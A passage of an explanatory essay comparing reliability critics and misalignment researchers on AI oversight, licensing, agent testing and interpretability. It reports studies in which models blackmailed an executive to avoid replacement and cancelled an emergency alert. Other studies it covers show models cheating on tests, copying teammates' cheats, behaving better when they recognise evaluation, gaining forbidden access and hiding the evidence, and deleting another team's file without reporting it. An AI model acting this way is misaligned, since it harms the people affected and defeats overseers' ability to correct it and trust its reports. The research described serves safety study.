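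Employees may know about such signs long before regulators do. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation. Russell, Bengio and Hinton endorsed it. SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers whose job involves managing catastrophic risks.

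Kapoor and Narayanan have also sought equivalent protection for outsiders. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), they, Shayne Longpre and others asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who probe their models in good faith. These researchers can find problems a company never looked for, so protecting them complements protecting insiders who can reveal what the company is hiding.

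### Who pays when an agent does harm

Liability should appeal to both groups because a court doesn't have to decide why an agent failed. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company suffers the same loss whether the agent made a mistake or pursued a goal nobody intended. Marcus argued for liability in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. Russell and Bengio also supported it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, at least for harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent. That condition may matter a lot, since the developer of an erratic system can often argue nobody could have foreseen what it did.

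In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People who suffer harm will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

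Liability deters ordinary failures well, because companies can insure against them and learn from each case. It is much weaker against the disasters that misalignment researchers fear. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so nine tenths of the cost falls on other people. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no court to sue in. Misalignment researchers therefore treat liability as a supplement to checks before release.

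### What Congress was considering

In early December 2026, the United States had a voluntary pledge but no federal law of this kind. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House in September that they would accept independent audits and strengthen their internal controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had until 31 December to hire external auditors. A company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one, and deciding what auditors should measure is a separate problem.

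Two weeks before the pledge, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups that deal with ordinary harms to the public wrote to the Senate together with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which focus on catastrophic risk. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), they demanded binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The letter is probably the clearest sign that the common ground extends beyond a few academics, although its arguments are mostly about catastrophic risk.

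Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

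| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs, Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Models must meet government safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

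The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Regulators could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research itself, which in effect would let them ban fully automated research. This provision is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors with nobody in charge, whereas the EU's oversight rules protect job applicants from bad decisions. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long at the current pace of progress. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and incident reporting among the bill's measures.

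People who fear misalignment don't always support strict rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business interests had won. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill after the backlash.

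### Why Narayanan and Kapoor resist licensing

Agreement on company oversight breaks down over licensing, where the reliability critics disagree among themselves. Marcus and Russell both asked for approval before release. Bengio and Russell argued in *Science* that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*.

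They doubted that licensing would work. The cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so more people can build one, and those who intend harm won't apply for a licence. They also thought licensing would make the world less safe. Only a few companies could meet the requirements, so thousands of products would depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would appear at once in every product built on it, which is the worst-day problem from the last section.

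The argument about cost is weaker for frontier models. Training a new one is still so expensive that a licensing authority would have only a handful of companies to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that licensing gains time at best, because cheaper models catch up. They could add that society has to use that time to build defences it would need anyway, but misalignment researchers would still welcome the time.

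By 2026 the US government was already approving releases informally. At its request, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this is, in effect, licensing. So approval is feasible, at least for American companies, but a government might abuse it. A judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute over Claude, and officials could have retaliated much more forcefully if they had also been able to refuse the company a licence.

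Narayanan and Kapoor accept some kinds of approval. They accept that the drug regulator supervises medical devices, and they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that society "can and must" regulate new high-consequence uses. They also share some of the worry that rules for high-risk AI can become too bureaucratic. They want regulators to judge how people use a model, not whether a company may build it. A regulator can test a sepsis tool on patients with sepsis, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

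Narayanan and Kapoor's approach doesn't cover harm that a model does before anyone sells it. In 2026, models broke out of their developers' test environments and hacked other companies. Rules that start when a hospital or a bank adopts a product would not have covered these incidents. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally. Narayanan and Kapoor could support that requirement and keep their principle by treating a company's own use of a model as a deployment. The company would then have to show that it could contain the model before giving it access to tools or the internet, but would not need a licence to train it.

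## Do both groups need the same tests?

Some tests are useful to both groups. Reliability critics want to know how often a system fails and how badly. Misalignment researchers also want to know what it does when it could gain something by breaking the rules. A long run of good results means much less to them if the system can tell a test from real use.

### How the Princeton researchers measured reliability

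Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, split each of their four dimensions of reliability into separate measures, for a total of twelve.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same result, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and the same cost | Little |
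| Robustness | How much accuracy survived when tools failed, data formats changed or users reworded requests | Already high for tool failures and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them | Much better calibration; mixed results on discrimination |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations |

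The 15 models range from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from 2026. Each agent attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with simulated customers who want refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

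Every agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. A language model then checked whether the agent had broken any rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

Over the 24 months that the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they were able to do.

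An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 for that task. It succeeds in all of five independent runs only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but it is almost certain to succeed at least once. A test that measures only whether the agent can ever do the task would therefore give it a perfect score.

Five runs are too few to measure one task well, and using so few makes agents look more consistent than they are. Over five runs, the 90% agent would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent with an even chance of success would score 0.2 instead of 0. So the small number of runs probably doesn't explain the low scores in the study. The researchers also turned off the randomness in the models' word choice where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent.

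Most agents coped well when a tool broke down, but many did worse when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt the same task in more ways.

Calibration has improved, but even a perfectly calibrated agent can leave its user with no idea which tasks to check. For example, an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated if it reports 80% confidence every time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and in some of the most recent models it got worse.

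Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that reliability still needs its own tests because no model is close to that accuracy on realistic tasks. Two results from November 2026 suggest that this is also true of newer models, though the gap is smaller on easy questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on the first try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, as Faisal reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the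 Easiest Questions* (2026). If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it should get four in a row right about 89% of the time. The results are close enough to this to suggest that the best models make scattered mistakes rather than failing whole families of questions. Most of the wrong answers across the 18 models involved pictures.

Models did far worse on agent tasks than on these questions. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) ran 12 recent models on agent tasks 53,100 times. Even the best model failed nearly four tasks in ten, and 15.7% of all attempts involved a safety failure.

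None of these tests is designed to detect an unintended goal. Rabanser and colleagues exclude the alignment of an agent's values from their study. Although they include two of the best-known sceptics about catastrophic misalignment, they warn that even an agent that scores well for consistency, robustness and calibration may be "pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". They add that a company might use high reliability scores to justify releasing a system too early.

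### Giving a model a reason to misbehave

Tests for misalignment usually put the model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it. The best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, June 2025), tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. In one scenario, the model controlled the company's email and had a goal, such as promoting American industry. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

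Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the misbehaviour but didn't end it.

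The experiments show that a model could take such a step if the situation pushed it to, but the percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in an office, because Lynch and colleagues had deliberately closed off most of the harmless options. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such case in real use.

In *LLMs*, a post from the same month, Marcus cited the experiments as evidence for his own view. Anthropic instructs its models not to harm people, so he concluded from the results, "The makers can't control their own systems." He warned readers not to mistake the models for people. In his view, no language model wants to kill anyone, but it can still issue an instruction that kills someone if a machine carries it out. He also called Anthropic's conclusions "spot on", including its advice to be careful about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight.

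Like the nuclear simulations he cited later, the experiments support Marcus's point about control better than his point about unpredictability. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail practically disappeared, as a misalignment researcher would expect of a system that breaks rules as a means to an end. Marcus could reply that the model was only continuing the story its testers had set up, and that a slightly different story would have produced something else. The experiments can't establish which description is right, but someone deciding whether to give an agent access to the company's email doesn't need to know. Marcus and Anthropic gave the same advice on that decision.

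### How often agents cheat

Blackmail needs an elaborate scenario, but agents also cheat in ordinary work. This is usually called *reward hacking*. An agent satisfies whatever measures its success without doing the job, as the agent in the boat race did. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of this behaviour. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

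| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for individual models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place relative to Gemini 4 Neon could easily change. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

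An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters to a company whose work resembles that one scenario.

One of Gray Swan's examples shows why its cheating test is useful to both groups. A tester asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan lists the test under loss of control, which concerns misalignment researchers. A reliability critic would group the deletion with the Replit agent's wiping of a live database.

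There is some evidence that cheating is a warning sign of worse behavior. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other respects, though. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

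### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share p of independent trials. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This formula gave the limits of 3% and 0.6% for Utah's acne pilot.

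Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing this for an AI system takes about 300,000 trials with no dangerous failures. A test that allows one failure takes about 475,000 trials.

This is more feasible for software than it sounds. If a trial takes ten minutes, 100 copies running at once can finish 300,000 in three weeks. But existing tests are much smaller. ShellBench's 53,100 runs come to 4,425 per model, so even a perfect record would only have shown a failure rate below about 1 in 1,475. Some targets are too strict for any test to verify. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and 1,000 copies of a system would have to run for more than 300 years to demonstrate that.

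The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. In the Princeton study, 130 runs on τ-bench consisted of five attempts at each of 26 tasks. If an agent's failures depend mostly on the task, the effective number of independent trials is closer to 26, and observing no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about a system may stop being valid when somebody changes the model, its instructions or its tools. They want engineers to retest whatever the change affects. A laboratory that releases a new model every few months would have to start its 300,000 trials again each time, and a company that rewrites the agent's instructions may have to repeat some of them.

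Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

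Suppose a company tests a single agent 300,000 times and never sees it cheat. The company then puts 256 copies to work together, and one of them meets an unusual task and cheats. The other copies are now in a situation that the tests didn't cover. Both groups have reason to worry about this. A reliability critic would point out that failures cluster, so one copy can't serve as a backup for another. A misalignment researcher would add that catching the first copy that cheats may not stop the rest from imitating it.

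### When a model recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the cars. A language model could behave well only during tests without anyone programming it to, because it can learn what tests look like from its training data.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

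Models tend to behave better when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This is a correlation, and what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stronger evidence. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, making the models more aware of a test reduced covert actions, and making them less aware had the opposite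 effect. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

These findings are about models from 2025, and such findings go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known results on 20 models released up to September 2026 and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, including six of the eleven about flattery and deception. The blackmail rates in particular may be a poor guide to Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour. The finding that models can recognise when they are being tested is less likely to be out of date, because this is an ability, and most of the effects that disappeared were mistakes that better models no longer make.

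The effect on the 3/n bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a system recognises a share r of its trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − r)n trials provide evidence, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If the system recognises 99% of 300,000 trials as tests, only 3,000 count, and the bound weakens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises them all, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use. Nobody knows how many of the trials it recognises, and asking the system is not a reliable way to find out.

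A model that misreads a date in real use will probably misread it in a test too, whether or not it recognises the test. But a misaligned model might behave well because it recognises the test. So 300,000 trials without a failure can give a reliability critic strong evidence that a model is reliable, but give a misalignment researcher only weak evidence that it is aligned, even if both accept every result.

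Reports from real use avoid the problem, since there is no test to recognise. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. About 17% involved destructive actions and 6% reward hacking, and 121 incidents caused severe harm. But nobody has verified the reports, and a language model classified them. There is also no count of how many times people used agents without trouble, though developers could supply one. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour is unknown: it would be about once in 2,800 tasks if the incidents come from ten million tasks, but once in 2.8 million if they come from ten billion.

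### What do the scores measure?

The groups' main scientific dispute about testing is over construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Narayanan and Kapoor trust benchmark scores less than the *AI 2027* team does, and both sides could cite research on cheating in 2026 as evidence.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and checked the logs to see how each model passed. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the system that ran the test. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information the testers didn't mean it to have.

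On the usual reading, more than a third of those passes are invalid, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Yet a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown an ability, even if it isn't the one the test was for. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a striking case. AISI had set up one exercise wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. That run was worthless as a measure of hacking within the rules, but it was some of the best evidence AISI had about whether the model stays within the rules when it can't succeed.

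In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Marcus would see a machine that can't follow instructions, and a misalignment researcher would see one that training has taught to value passing. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model means to deceive, so both sides can use its results. It found cheating in every model it checked for it, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

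Critics tend to say that scores on capability tests are too high. They can argue that misalignment tests also exaggerate, because the testers built a situation that invites the alarming behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compared research on scheming AI with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It criticised both for relying on anecdotes and for reading human motives into behaviour. Misalignment researchers have the opposite worry about the same tests, that reassuring results are too good because the model behaved better than it would outside the test.

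Both complaints can be right about different tests, and better experimental design helps with each. For example, Lynch and colleagues ran a version of their test without the threat or the conflict, which showed that something in the situation caused the blackmail. Researchers could also check whether a test predicts behavior outside the test. If the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's table also cause more trouble per thousand tasks in real offices, the test measures something that matters. Otherwise, the ranking may mostly reflect how well each model copes with Gray Swan's scenarios.

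A mistake in the test can also look like a fault in the agent. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, nearly every agent's measured predictability improved. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task and reports high confidence but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. This validity problem in the sceptics' own measure of reliability made the agents look worse than they were.

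### Which tests serve both groups

The test most likely to serve both groups is to run the same tasks many times and record the worst outcome as well as the average. A reliability critic learns how far to trust the system, and a misalignment researcher learns whether it does something alarming in one run out of a hundred, which a single run would probably miss. An audit for cheating is nearly as useful, because researchers can use the same logs to correct an inflated capability score and to measure how often the model breaks rules. Reliability engineers are already moving toward tests that serve both groups. Pan and colleagues, for example, count an agent's unauthorised or dishonest conduct as a reliability failure, whatever caused it.

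Critics and researchers would also both benefit from trials with groups of agents and from random checks of real work like those in Utah's pilot. But random checks only suit work where a mistake is tolerable, because the check often comes after the AI has acted.

Other tests matter much more to one group. A misalignment researcher learns little about a model's goals by rewording a customer's request in five ways. Disguising a test as real use takes a lot of effort that a reliability critic might prefer to put into more trials, though a critic would still want to know if a model was more careful in tests than in real use.

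The groups would also interpret a passing result differently. If an agent completes 300,000 varied trials without a dangerous failure, a reliability critic has a reasonable case for letting it do that job. A misalignment researcher would first ask how many of the trials the agent had recognised as tests, which no behavioural test can establish with confidence. The external auditors that six AI companies promised to hire by 31 December could begin with repeated runs and cheating audits, since the two groups don't need to agree about what goes on inside the model to use them.

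## Do interpretability, formal proof or a different design serve both groups?

Interpretability methods examine what goes on inside a model. They might show how many of its trials an agent recognised as tests, which watching its behaviour can't establish. Some researchers would rather prove in advance that a system will stay within limits, or build it from parts that people can understand.

### What each group hopes to see

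Reliability critics want to know what caused an error so that they can be warned before it happens again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asked Google's Gemma 3 model to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 runs Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. The names had caused the error, so a programmer should expect similar errors wherever a name suggests a range that the code doesn't follow.

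Misalignment researchers want signs of goals that behaviour doesn't reveal. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave itself more access to a computer than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into English described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, though from the behaviour alone it could have been ordinary tidying of files (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*).

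### How to turn a model's activity into text

That tool is a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in May, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The method works as follows:

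1. Researchers record one activation, h, from the model they are studying.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, turns h into a short description in English.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces ĥ, its best guess at the original numbers.
4. Training adjusts the second and third models to make the squared distance between the two lists, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible.

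The reconstructor can only get close to the activation h if the description carries information about it, but this training doesn't reward the description for being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who developed the same idea independently, found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the loop worked. It didn't mean the descriptions were good, because a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately.

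The descriptions contain false details. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the model was reading a notice about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly mentioned raising awareness of Korean studies, but placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. When the researchers rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. Rewarding true claims only in a short final phase worked better. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details.

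### How well the translations work

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the method could catch a model making things up. They wrote 62 office tasks, such as looking up an identifier, that were impossible because information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reliably invented an answer without disclosing that it had done so. Another model then read descriptions of Qwen's activations around the invented answer and looked for signs that Qwen was treating it as fake, such as the phrase "mock license records". The method raised a false alarm about 1% of the time when Qwen had invented nothing.

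A 1% false-alarm rate, though low for an experiment, is high for everyday monitoring. If 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain an invention, the method will raise about 100 false alarms. Even if it catches all 10 inventions, only one alarm in 11 will be correct. A reliability critic could probably tolerate this, because a clerk can check whether a licence number exists. A misalignment researcher has a harder job, because nobody can look up whether a model had the motive a description attributes to it.

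Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that matters more to reliability critics. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming the inputs in the Gemma example, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. The agents did just as well with the transcript alone as with any of the tools. This held for both models studied and for agents from three different companies.

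The translations usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers had found the cause of Gemma's error by changing the prompt and counting, which anyone can do without looking inside the model.

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to find it. So they currently seem more useful to misalignment researchers than to reliability critics. But a planted behaviour may be easier to find than a goal that arose by accident.

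The tools can also help with models that recognise tests. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to find cases in which the model classified its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. With enough of these readings, researchers could estimate how often a model recognises a test, and so how far to trust a clean test record. Missed cases or false positives would skew the estimate.

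### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to understand neural networks completely by splitting them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in its products, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

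One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have broken into real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to investigate what they were "thinking".

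Monitors of this kind could lose their value if developers retrained a model until the monitor stopped raising alarms. The model might have stopped misbehaving, or it might have learned to misbehave with activations that the verbaliser describes as harmless.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, still pursues the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. His main example is an old image-recognition network in which researchers could understand almost none of the last layer's neurons. After ordinary improvements to the design, they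 could understand 99–100% of them, with no change to the network's size or training data.

If this holds up, it would help both groups, but knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing what the whole model will do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

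### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

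Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its workings are secret, and it may use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program that produced a list of three rules about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The rules predict that a person will be arrested again if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or if the person has more than three previous offences. A defendant's lawyer can apply these rules by hand and can object to them, for instance because they treat men and women differently.

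The invented details in Anthropic's translations are a good example of what Rudin warned about. Her remedy would also have helped with the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, because doctors who could read the tool's rules would probably have noticed that it relied on other doctors' prescriptions.

But she found that readable models were as accurate as opaque ones mostly where the data came in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or hold a conversation. Some researchers are trying to make language models more readable. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), for example, describes a network whose units are sparse and clear-cut by design, so that researchers don't have to search for meaningful units afterwards. For now, Rudin's advice works best for narrow decisions, which worry reliability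 critics more than misalignment researchers, but it gives both groups a reason not to use a language model where a short list of rules would work.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A computer checks every step of the proof. Until recently this took experts years, so hardly anyone did it for ordinary software.

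In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of varied data to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz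 tests had missed.

A proof like this is much stronger than passing every test, because it covers every possible 64-megabyte input, including any that an attacker might choose. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so 300,000 tests would cover almost none of them.

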